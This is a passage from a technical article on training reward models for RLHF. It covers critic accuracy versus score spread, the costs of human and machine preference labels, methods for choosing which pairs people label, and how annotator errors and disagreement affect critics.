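Malik and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the critics. The least accurate critics produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring critics barely improved the policy. These came from a different *lineage*, meaning that the critic and the policy started from differently trained versions of a language model. Performance also dropped when the critic had learned from a different mix of prompts than the policy was training on. The researchers therefore advise applying a top critic's training recipe to one's own model instead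 of downloading the critic itself.

The smallest Qwen3 critic scores 61.3, which is within the range where extra accuracy made no difference. This is encouraging for small critics but not conclusive, because all 17 critics had to use the policy's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), which ruled out Qwen3 models.

### The spread of a critic's scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why accuracy is not enough in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. A training step makes a draft more likely if it scores above the average for the policy's current drafts, and the size of the change depends on how far above. If all the likely drafts have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even when the order is perfect.

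Suppose the policy writes an apology 49% of the time, an explanation 49% of the time and a garbled letter 2% of the time, and that staff prefer them in that order. Three critics give these scores, all between −1 and 1:

| Critic | Apology | Explanation | Garbled | Pairs in the right order | Variance of scores | Apologies after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.29 | 61% |
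| Bunched | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Stretched | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | 71% |

The last column applies the basic policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 and no KL penalty. Each draft's logit, the number from which the policy computes the draft's probability, changes by that probability times the draft's score minus the average score. With the even critic, the average is 0.47, so the apology's logit rises by 0.49 × (1 − 0.47), or 0.26. With the bunched critic, the average is 0.91, and the logit rises by only 0.04. Both critics are perfectly accurate, but the bunched one uses most of its range to separate garbled letters, which the policy almost never writes, from everything else.

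Which critic works best depends on the policy. The stretched critic gets a pair wrong but still trains this policy fastest, because its mistake involves the garbled letter. The same mistake would matter a great deal for a policy that often wrote garbled letters and never apologised.

Razin and colleagues prove versions of both points. They show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. Their proof that an inaccurate critic can beat a perfect one assumes a simplified policy in which each output has its own adjustable probability, as in the example.

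Their experiments used real language models, with a large reward model as the annotator. They trained five critics on different mixtures of the starting policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. They added a sixth critic that was perfectly accurate but whose scores they had squeezed close together. They also trained a policy on the annotator's own scores. They put all the scores on the same scale, since otherwise multiplying a critic's scores by ten would increase its measured spread.

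After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a critic's variance and −0.40 with its accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate critic, whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range, trained the policy much more slowly than the less accurate critics did. For the first couple of passes, some critics worked better than the annotator's own scores.

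The negative figure for accuracy is partly a result of the design, because there were only seven sets of scores and the researchers had built one to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship varies with the critics chosen. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With an inaccurate critic, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, while policies trained with accurate critics reached the same true reward with less movement from their starting point. In another test, which used public critics, training with the critic that had the widest spread raised that critic's own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. For picking the best of several drafts, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate critic is always the best choice.

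Training a critic on the policy's own outputs can also widen the spread without a larger model. Of the five trained critics, the one trained entirely on the public dataset had a variance of 0.31 on the policy's outputs and ranked 58.7% of pairs of those outputs correctly. The one trained entirely on the policy's outputs had a variance of 0.63 and ranked 66.0% correctly. Its accuracy on the public dataset was much lower (63.0% against 76.2%), so an engineer who compared the two on that dataset alone would have picked the worse one for training the policy.

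### When a small critic is enough

A small critic is most likely to be good enough on a narrow task. The Atari critics had only a few layers, but each dealt with a single game. On RewardBench 2, the smallest Qwen3 critic fell furthest behind the largest on factuality and ties, which call for broad knowledge or fine calibration. If a program checks the facts in each complaint reply, judging the reply's other qualities is a much smaller job than judging replies to any customer question.

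The drafts a small critic scores should also resemble the ones that staff have compared. A large model trained on millions of varied comparisons might judge an unfamiliar kind of letter sensibly, but a head fitted to 2,000 comparisons of late-parcel replies has much less relevant data to draw on if the policy starts producing replies that offer vouchers.

Training moves the policy away from the drafts that staff have seen, so the critic needs frequent refitting. A small critic makes this easier, since a head takes half a minute to refit and the desk could do it after every batch of comparisons. If the embeddings come from the policy, though, each policy update changes them, and the desk would have to recompute those of old drafts to match the new ones before refitting. At 0.06 seconds each, the 20,000 drafts in 10,000 comparisons would take about 20 minutes. A separate frozen model avoids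 the problem but adds a pass for every new draft. Either way, staff would need far longer to read the next batch of drafts than the computer would need to update the critic.

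## What human labels cost and which ones to buy

When a critic is cheap to run and refit, most of the cost of an annotation loop is paying annotators. The 2017 estimate of 0.7 cents per comparison assumed the minimum wage and clips that people could judge in a few seconds. Text takes longer to judge, and recent prices range from under ten cents to tens of dollars per label.

### Current prices

The cheapest human labels are for short texts and simple questions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid workers on the recruitment site Prolific to mark hate speech in TikTok comments. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) had three crowd workers label the opinions in each text. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" meant one person or several.

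None of those tasks involved comparing two outputs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers which of two legal documents was better, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. They valued large-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the other lawyers' time at $125. The large-firm lawyers worked for free, so the $32 in the table is the value of their time rather than a payment.

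| Labeller | Task | Price per label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Hate speech | $0.08 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Crowd worker | Opinions in a text | $0.18 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Crowd worker | Meaning of "they" | $0.41 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Local student | Meaning of "they" | $0.69 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Lawyer at $125 an hour | Comparing legal documents | $4 | Yang and colleagues |
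| Lawyer at $1,000 an hour | Comparing legal documents | $32 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate speech | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Language model on one's own machines | Opinions in a text | $0.0025 at most | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Opinions in a text | $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |

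Labels can cost much more than their advertised price. The crowd workers in the pronoun study cost $0.41 per label, but the researchers had to pay all of them and kept only some workers' labels, so each usable label cost $0.93, more than a usable label from the students. The crowd workers were still cheaper per correct label, at $0.60 against the students' $0.85, but without gold references, researchers can't tell which labels are correct.

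The price of an expert's comparison depends heavily on how carefully the expert reads. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of language models on professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. At $125 an hour, each one costs more than thirty times as much as one of the lawyers' comparisons. The lawyers may have saved time by relying on length. Yang and colleagues had some of them judge 300 further pairs, in which the weaker document had been rewritten to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better document was associated with its length, though in legal work a longer document may be more thorough.

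Comparing documents was a better use of lawyers' time than scoring them. A lawyer needed a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document against an expert-written checklist. The resulting scores ranked the better document first 54.2% of the time, barely above chance, while direct comparisons did so 66.9% of the time.

The machine-label prices of $0.0025 and $0.36 are also only estimates. They assume about 10,000 tokens per text, and a short complaint with two drafts would need far fewer. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no price for its language-model labels, on the grounds that any figure would be misleading, but the researchers spent far less on them than on human annotators.

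### The cost of a mixed scheme

Suppose a critic or LLM judge labels every pair and people label a share of them as well. If N is the number of pairs, f the share that goes to people, h the price of a human comparison and c the price of a machine one, the total is

N(f × h + c).

Say the complaints desk has 10,000 pairs of draft replies, and a staff member paid $20 an hour needs three minutes per pair, so h is $1. The speed of an early judge model gives a rough idea of c. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) report in *JudgeLM* that the 7-billion-parameter version judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics cards. That is 0.4 card-hours in total, or $0.0002 per pair if a card rents for $2.50 an hour.

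| Who labels | f | h | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 100% | $1 | none | $10,000 |
| Staff and small critic | 50% | $1 | $0.0002 | $5,002 |
| Staff and small critic | 10% | $1 | $0.0002 | $1,002 |
| Staff and expensive LLM judge | 10% | $1 | $0.36 | $4,600 |
| Crowd workers only | 100% | $0.18 | none | $1,800 |
| Crowd workers and expensive LLM judge | 10% | $0.18 | $0.36 | $3,780 |
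| Senior lawyers only | 100% | $32 | none | $320,000 |
| Senior lawyers and small critic | 10% | $32 | $0.0002 | $32,002 |

With a small critic, f × h is almost the entire cost, so a cheaper critic would save almost nothing. A mixed scheme saves money only if c is less than (1 − f) × h, which rules out an expensive judge when the annotators are cheap crowd workers. The formula also leaves out setup costs, and a month of an engineer's time could easily cost more than the $9,000 the desk would save.

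Careful selection saves much more money when people do the labelling than when a language model does. In the hate-speech study, labelling 530 chosen comments instead of 3,800 cut the cost of human labels from $316 to $44, but the cost of GPT-5.2 labels fell only from $4.10 to $0.57. A language model may as well label everything, and the effort should go into choosing which items people label.

### Choosing pairs by the critic's uncertainty

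If a critic gives each of two drafts a 50% chance of winning, that single prediction doesn't show how much a label would teach it. The drafts may be equally good, in which case a label would teach the critic little. Or the critic may never have learned about the feature that distinguishes them, such as an offer of a voucher, in which case a label could teach it a lot.

An ensemble can distinguish the two cases because its members should all predict 50% only in the first. The 2017 experiments used three critics to choose pairs this way, and on some tasks the method did worse than random choice. Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 and report much larger savings.

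A hundred complete critics of nine billion parameters each would take far too much compute, so the members of this ensemble share one language model and differ only in their heads. Each member's score is the sum of the outputs of two small networks, one with random parameters that never change and one trained on the comparisons. Training makes the members' scores more similar on drafts like those that annotators have compared, but the fixed random networks keep the scores different on unfamiliar drafts. The extra networks add well under 5% to the critic's parameters.

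For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, which make 120 pairs. The program computes every ensemble member's prediction for each pair and sends the annotator the pair on which the predictions vary most. For one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The variance was lowest for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and an annotator's choice between those two would tell us little because they give the same answer.

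Asghari and colleagues compared this method with offline, periodic and online training, all of which chose pairs at random. The periodic version retrains the critic and the policy from their starting points in every round, using all the data so far. Shorter rounds work better, but the repeated training then takes a lot of computation. The online version avoids this retraining by only adjusting the existing critic and policy after each batch.

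In earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Engineers can delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate, or they can go back to a version of the policy from before it, but either way they lose some performance. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the training signal.

The signal for a response is the critic's estimate of its chance of beating the other one, minus 0.5. If the apology has an 80% chance of beating the explanation, its signal is 0.3, which raises its probability, and the explanation's signal is −0.3, which lowers its probability. Adding 0.05 to both signals changes them to 0.35 and −0.25. The gap between them is still 0.6, but the upward push is now larger than the downward one. A plausible reason this helps is that lowering the probability of one letter doesn't determine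 what the policy will write instead, and many small downward pushes could add up to nonsense.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched offline training on 200,000. At $1 each, the comparisons would cost less than $20,000 instead of $200,000. Choosing pairs well accounts for only part of this tenfold saving, because the full method also updates continuously and uses the nudge. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier research on active exploration found two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

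They also project a thousandfold saving, with one million comparisons matching a billion used for offline training. They got this figure by fitting a two-parameter curve to each method's win rate and extrapolating both curves. They had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times as much data as they had. Small errors in the fit could change the projected saving enormously, and nobody is likely to collect a billion comparisons to test it.

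Even the tenfold saving comes from simulated labels. The same Gemini-based reward model made the choices and scored the trained policy. The reward model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the critic uses the same formula, so it started with the correct model of its annotator. People may also find the chosen pairs harder to judge than random ones, because the method picks drafts that differ in unfamiliar ways. Such a pair could take staff five minutes instead of three, or lead to more mistakes.

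The experiment is good evidence that an online loop with well-chosen pairs needs fewer labels than an offline one, but we don't yet know how many fewer it would need with human annotators.

### Drafts that the policy rarely writes

Choosing the best of the 120 possible pairs only helps if the sixteen drafts contain something worth asking staff about. If one reply in a thousand offers a voucher, sixteen drafts have a 1.6% chance of including one. Staff may therefore make hundreds of comparisons without judging a reply that offers a voucher.

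Some researchers respond with an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward meant to make the policy try unfamiliar outputs. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that a common version fails to do this. It encourages the critic to give scores under which the best possible policy would earn a high reward. But that policy also has to stay close to the starting model, so training can most easily raise the bonus by raising the scores of replies the starting model already writes often.

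The paper proves that with the usual KL penalty, this bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus at all. With several other measures of distance, it favours familiar replies. The paper proposes a version that corrects for how often the starting model gives each reply, so that rare replies benefit most. This version generally did better than earlier bonuses in the paper's tests.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on what people have already compared. They describe each pair by a list of numbers ψ, the difference between the two responses' features, and keep a running matrix

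V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where the sum covers all past comparisons, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus for a new pair grows with √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

Suppose there are just two features, how apologetic a letter is and whether it offers a voucher. Staff have compared 99 pairs that differed by 1 in apology and not at all in vouchers. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of V are 100 for apology and 1 for vouchers. The value for a new pair that differs by 1 only in apology is √(1/100), or 0.1, and for a pair that differs by 1 only in vouchers it is √(1/1), or 1. The voucher pair therefore gets ten times the bonus. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over several earlier methods, but their method trains the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate critic, so the gain may be different in a loop that has one.

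Asghari and colleagues measure uncertainty directly with an ensemble that adds few parameters. This suggests that direct measurement is practical, at least for a critic of nine billion parameters, although Li and colleagues say it generally takes too much computing for large language models. Writing sixteen drafts for every comparison probably takes more computing than the ensemble does.

### Labels from language models

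The other way to save money is to let a language model make most of the comparisons. For JudgeLM, an early example, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 100,000 questions, then trained judges with 7 to 33 billion parameters to reproduce its verdicts. They report over 90% agreement with GPT-4, which they note is higher than the 82% agreement between people on another test. But the two figures measure different things, and a judge that closely matches GPT-4 also reproduces its mistakes.

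Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave different scores and judgements for most pairs when given a reference answer. Their own judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first, and training on each pair in both orders reduced this bias.

Researchers also train policies on labels from language models, a method called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) that is older than JudgeLM. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues from 2022 and by Lee, Phatale and colleagues from 2023. It adds that label quality depends on the prompt, the difficulty of the task, and the ability and biases of the judging model.

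Language models' judgments of professional work come fairly close to experts' by one measure but not by another. The automatic grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Yang and colleagues had models rank three versions of each legal document by comparing them in pairs. The models' rankings correlated with the lawyers' at an average of 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These averages are rough, since each of the 30 tasks had only three versions to rank, but they give no reason to think that paying for the larger model brings closer agreement with lawyers.

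### Sending people the doubtful labels

If a language model mislabels a quarter of the desk's 10,000 pairs, 2,500 labels are wrong. Staff who check 600 pairs at random will correct about 150 of them. They could correct far more if they knew which pairs were most likely to be mislabeled.

Xu and colleagues use the critic for this in their method, RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback). RLTHF first has a language model such as GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a critic on those labels. For each pair, it subtracts the critic's score for the labelled loser from its score for the labelled winner. The critic scores all the drafts by the same learned patterns, so it can't fit every label. A label that contradicts the pattern in the others tends to get a small or negative difference, even though the critic trained on it.

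The program sorts the pairs by this difference and looks for two places where the resulting curve bends sharply. Before the first bend, which Xu and colleagues call the elbow, the critic clearly agrees with the label. After the second, the knee, labels are often wrong. Suppose the elbow is at a difference of 2 and the knee at 0.1. Four pairs of complaint replies might then fare as follows:

| Pair | Winner's score minus loser's | What happens |
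|---|---|---|
| Apology labelled better than a curt refusal | 3.0 | The label stays |
| Long explanation labelled better than a short one | 0.8 | The pair waits for a later round |
| Voucher labelled better than a refund | −0.3 | Staff compare the two |
| Garbled letter labelled better than an apology | −2.6 | The program reverses the label |

The last pair needs no human check because its difference is beyond −2, the mirror image of the elbow. Xu and colleagues argue that labels that conflict this strongly with the rest are very likely wrong. Human checking starts at −2.

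The next critic trains on the human labels and the machine labels that look safe. Because there are few human labels, Xu and colleagues repeat each one four times. They leave out most of the machine labels near the knee at first, then add more as the labels get cleaner. They repeat this cycle on a random quarter of the data, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each round, and the final critic labels the whole set.

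They tested the method on two public sets of human comparisons, one about helpful and harmless answers and the other about the Reddit summaries. The critic's accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the first set, with human labels for 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the second, with 7%. Using the final critic to label everything and training again raised accuracy further, to 91.8% and 89.6%.

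The critic's accuracy rose by 15 points, which is more than correcting labels one by one can explain. Even if every human label on the first set had fixed a mistake, the share of correct labels would have risen by only 6 points. The rest of the gain must have come from reversing labels automatically, dropping doubtful ones and applying what the critic learned from people to pairs that nobody checked.

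Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the labels and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the results with a policy that had only imitated good responses:

| Source of labels | Win rate, helpful and harmless answers | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
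| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat even the full set of human labels by about two points. The comparison with random checking is more useful to someone with a fixed budget because both methods used the same number of human labels.

However, Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels in these experiments from the public data and hired no annotators. They fitted a critic to those labels and reversed every label the critic's scores contradicted, which was 25% of the first set and 20% of the second. They then treated the revised labels as the truth, both for the human corrections and for the accuracy figures. They did this because the original labels contain many mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Policies trained on the revised labels did somewhat better than policies trained on the originals.

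The main worry for a real project would be that the method sends people the hardest pairs, where they are likely to make the most mistakes, and then counts each answer four times. The experiment removes this problem because the answers to those pairs already agreed with a critic's judgments. The correct answers were also unusually easy for another critic to learn. A 93% or 94% saving in human labels is therefore probably too optimistic for an actual complaints desk.

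The method also depends on repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful machine labels. When Xu and colleagues removed both steps, the critic reached only about 76% on both sets after five rounds of human checking, compared with 87.7% and 83.7% for the complete method. With no human labels at all, the critic stayed near 75%.

### Human labels as examples for the judge

In the first stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues instead train the critic on labels from language models and test it on a small set of pairs that people have labelled very carefully. When the critic gets one of these pairs wrong, a program searches a large pool for up to eight similar pairs and sends them to the language models for labelling. If the critic gives the answer people preferred a probability of 60%, the program fetches four pairs, and at 90% it fetches only one. More labels therefore go to the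 kinds of question on which the critic performs worst.

The human labels also serve as examples for the language models. When the models judge a pair, the prompt includes the most similar pairs that people have labelled. One human label can therefore guide many machine labels, which suits a project whose experts are expensive.

In the first of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of checking improved the critic's average score. Filtering the data with language models alone hardly helped. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points, and having people check the pairs raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting critic. Human judgement was clearly worth more per pair, but the examples recovered a good part of the difference at little cost.

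The second stage covers tens of millions of pairs that already have labels, and no person checks them. If the critic gives the existing label a probability above 50%, the label stays. Otherwise language models decide. There is some evidence that this process finds real mistakes. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on the 14 million pairs they had thrown out and added those pairs to their best critic's training data, its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

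### Confident mistakes

All these methods use the critic to choose which pairs people look at, so people may never see its confident mistakes. Suppose that in every pair about a rude driver, the language model at the complaints desk wrongly labels the letter that defends the driver as the better one. The labels are consistent, so the critic learns the pattern. RLTHF then puts these pairs before the elbow, among the labels it treats as safest. The members of an ensemble trained on the same labels would also agree on these pairs, and the rule in *Skywork-Reward-V2* would keep all of them.

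The methods work well on mistakes that contradict other labels but poorly on repeated mistakes. This problem gets worse in later rounds, because training the critic on labels it has already accepted only makes it more confident.

In Xu and colleagues' method, the user judges a small sample of the critic's most confident labels before the first round, less than 0.1% of the data, and rewrites the instructions if the critic's labels often differ from their own. This sample is large enough to reveal that the language model has misunderstood the whole task, but too small to reveal much else. For the desk's 10,000 pairs, it would contain at most nine. If letters about rude drivers make up 3% of the pairs, there is a 76% chance that nine random pairs include none of them.

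The remedy is to set aside part of the human budget for pairs chosen at random from those the critic would have kept. The desk could pay for 1,000 human comparisons, 700 on the pairs where the critic is least confident and 300 drawn at random from the other 9,300. About nine of the 300 would concern rude drivers, and a supervisor reading the disagreements would probably notice that all nine went the same way. If the machine labels are wrong on 10% of the unchecked pairs, the random sample would put the error rate between about 7% and 13%. The 700 doubtful pairs can't provide that estimate, because the critic's accuracy on its hardest cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

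The audit costs $300 of the $1,002 total, and its labels will teach the critic less than 300 well-chosen ones would. These random labels can also be used later to correct estimates of the critic's overall accuracy. For both purposes, staff should compare the drafts without seeing the machine's label, so that it doesn't sway them. Even then, the audit will miss any mistakes that staff also make. If they like long letters as much as the language model does, their labels will match the model's and the audit will find no error.

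## Errors in human labels and errors in the critic

A random audit compares the critic's labels with human labels, which also contain errors. Papers on preference learning tend to call anything that spoils a label "noise", but the term covers three problems with different remedies.

*Slips* are random errors, such as when a clerk prefers the apology letter but clicks on the voucher letter, and collecting more labels averages them out. In a *real disagreement*, two clerks prefer different letters, so neither label is a mistake. The critic can also make systematic errors, such as scoring long letters too highly.

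### How often people agree

One way to look for labeling errors is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were consistent in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

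Different people agree with each other at similar rates. For HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that 50 new people who judged pairs from that set matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement among its own annotators, against 60–75% elsewhere. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an overall rate of 72% for the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. The researchers on Stiennon's project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing them. That suggests much of their disagreement came from things one of them had missed, although people also give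 way to each other in discussion.

These rates limit how accurate a critic can appear, because the labels used to test it vary in the same way. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of annotators would choose the same draft. Two annotators then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a critic that always predicts the popular choice matches an annotator's label 80% of the time. Annotators would also agree 68% of the time if they were unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but the best possible critic would match a label only 68% of the time. If annotators agree at rate a, the best possible critic's accuracy against one annotator's label is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

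| Labels | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same people after three days, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% | 68–80% |
| HH-RLHF, new participants and existing labels, Wu | 56% | 56–67% |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators | 63% | 63–75% |
| *TaP*, different annotators | 80% | 80–89% |
| Reddit summaries, different annotators | 72% | 72–83% |

The ranges are rough because the formula ignores ties and assumes that both labels come from the same group of people. Even so, a critic with 72% accuracy on HH-RLHF may have little left to learn from that dataset, and a reported accuracy of 95% would suggest that someone had filtered the test labels.

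Filtering explains some of the high agreement in recent datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted *kappa* of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which those three were still far apart. If there were only two options, any five judgements would include three that match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even from guesses. Their scale had six options, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a similar clean-up that also included human reviews of every label.

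Asking annotators for reasons may not catch their mistakes. In another part of Wu's study, people chose the better of two responses and then explained their choice on a new page. On some trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. People didn't notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and many wrote a justification for the wrong response. The original choices weren't necessarily random, but if a website recorded the wrong choice, annotators would often justify it in their written explanations.

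People make systematic errors as well. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare answers in seven languages, six of which used instructions translated from the same twenty English ones. When asked which answer sounded more natural, the Hindi annotators called 2.5% of pairs a tie, while the French annotators called 95.1% a tie. The answers differed between languages, but probably not enough to explain this gap. The study had only 15 annotators across all seven languages, so it is more likely that a few people used the tie option very differently. Collecting more labels from the same people would not change that.

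### What random errors do to the scores

Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips in the critic's formula. They assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of preferring the higher-scoring output becomes

0.9 × σ(d) + 0.05,

where d is the score gap. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a contrary answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. As Christiano and colleagues point out, people have a constant chance of making an error, however obvious the right answer is.

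With a gap of 5, the plain model gives a probability of 0.993 that the annotator picks the higher-scoring output, and the adjusted model gives 0.94. If the annotator picks the other output, the adjustment reduces the loss from 5.0 to 2.9. The slope of the loss, which determines how far the label moves the scores, falls more sharply, from 0.99 to 0.11. At a gap of 1, a contrary label has a slope of 0.61 under the adjusted model, so the critic now learns more from a contrary label when the scores are close than when they are far apart. This protects a good critic from annotators' slips, but it also slows the correction of a critic that scores the wrong output much higher, because it reduces the effect of the labels that would correct it.

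Without such an adjustment, wrong labels shrink the scores. Take two drafts with a true gap of 2, so that staff prefer the better one 88% of the time. If a fault in the form reverses 20% of labels at random, the better draft wins

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73

of the recorded comparisons. The gap that produces 73% is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The critic still ranks the drafts correctly, as it would at any error rate below 50%, given enough labels. But "enough" is more than before: for close pairs, it takes about 1/(1 − 2 × 0.2)², or 2.8, times as many labels to tell which draft is better. Large gaps shrink most, with a gap of 5 falling to 1.4, so the critic has trouble telling a good draft from a superb one. Smaller scores also give the KL penalty more weight in policy training.

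Engineers who know the error rate ε can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for DPO, and the same algebra works for a critic:

[(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over random reversals, equals the loss on the correct labels. At a gap of 2 and ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a reversed one. The weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, is 0.13, the same as the uncorrected loss on a correct label. When ε is 0.5, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

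The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 38.97% for HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's researchers and annotators disagreed on 37% of cases, so the estimate probably counts real disagreements as errors. Correcting for a rate that high would treat the opinions of a large minority as labeling errors.

### Training on wrong labels

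Recent experiments mostly support the arithmetic. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a critic with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones, about half of which would be correct by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, and 75.7% with half of them random. With only random labels, it was 53.2%, close to guessing.

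Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained critics with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the score gaps shrank much faster. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller critic and 33% for the larger one. For small gaps, the calculation above predicts halving at 25%. A team that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss of signal.

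Noise can also leave a critic with a systematic error. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. With 50% of labels reversed, the labels carried no information about quality, but the critic's scores still tended to favour longer responses. When this critic picked the best of up to 64 responses, the winning score kept rising with the number of candidates, but a critic trained on the original labels rated the winners no higher than random picks. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues also found that critics trained on pairs with conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

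All these calculations assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but people presumably make mistakes most often on close pairs. Wu tested whether this matters by reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest score gaps changed which response the small critic preferred in 23% of cases. Reversing them on the closest pairs changed it in 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44%). This test is harsher than real mistakes because it reversed every close pair, which trained the critic on consistently wrong labels for them.

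A training method can instead estimate a separate error rate for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates these rates from features such as length. Policies trained with its method withstood artificially reversed labels better than those trained with standard methods, including DPO. With real annotators, though, a program can't easily distinguish a short letter chosen by mistake from one chosen because people like short letters.

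### Earlier simulations of imperfect annotators

The simulated teachers in B-Pref are an early attempt to include several human failings:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so most mistakes are on close pairs |
| Mistake | Names the wrong clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip has enough reward |
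| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end of the clip counts most |

Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms with each teacher, including an updated version of the 2017 method. Wrong labels from the Mistake and Stoc teachers often hurt performance. The critics used the plain formula with no error term, so the results don't show how much an error term would have helped. Only the Myopic teacher errs systematically, and none of the teachers is swayed by anything irrelevant to the task, as an annotator who likes long letters would be.

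Gooding and Mansoor asked whether a project should collect only comparisons that annotators agree on. From the Reddit summaries, they made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: the comparisons with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The critic trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst, and the one trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate.

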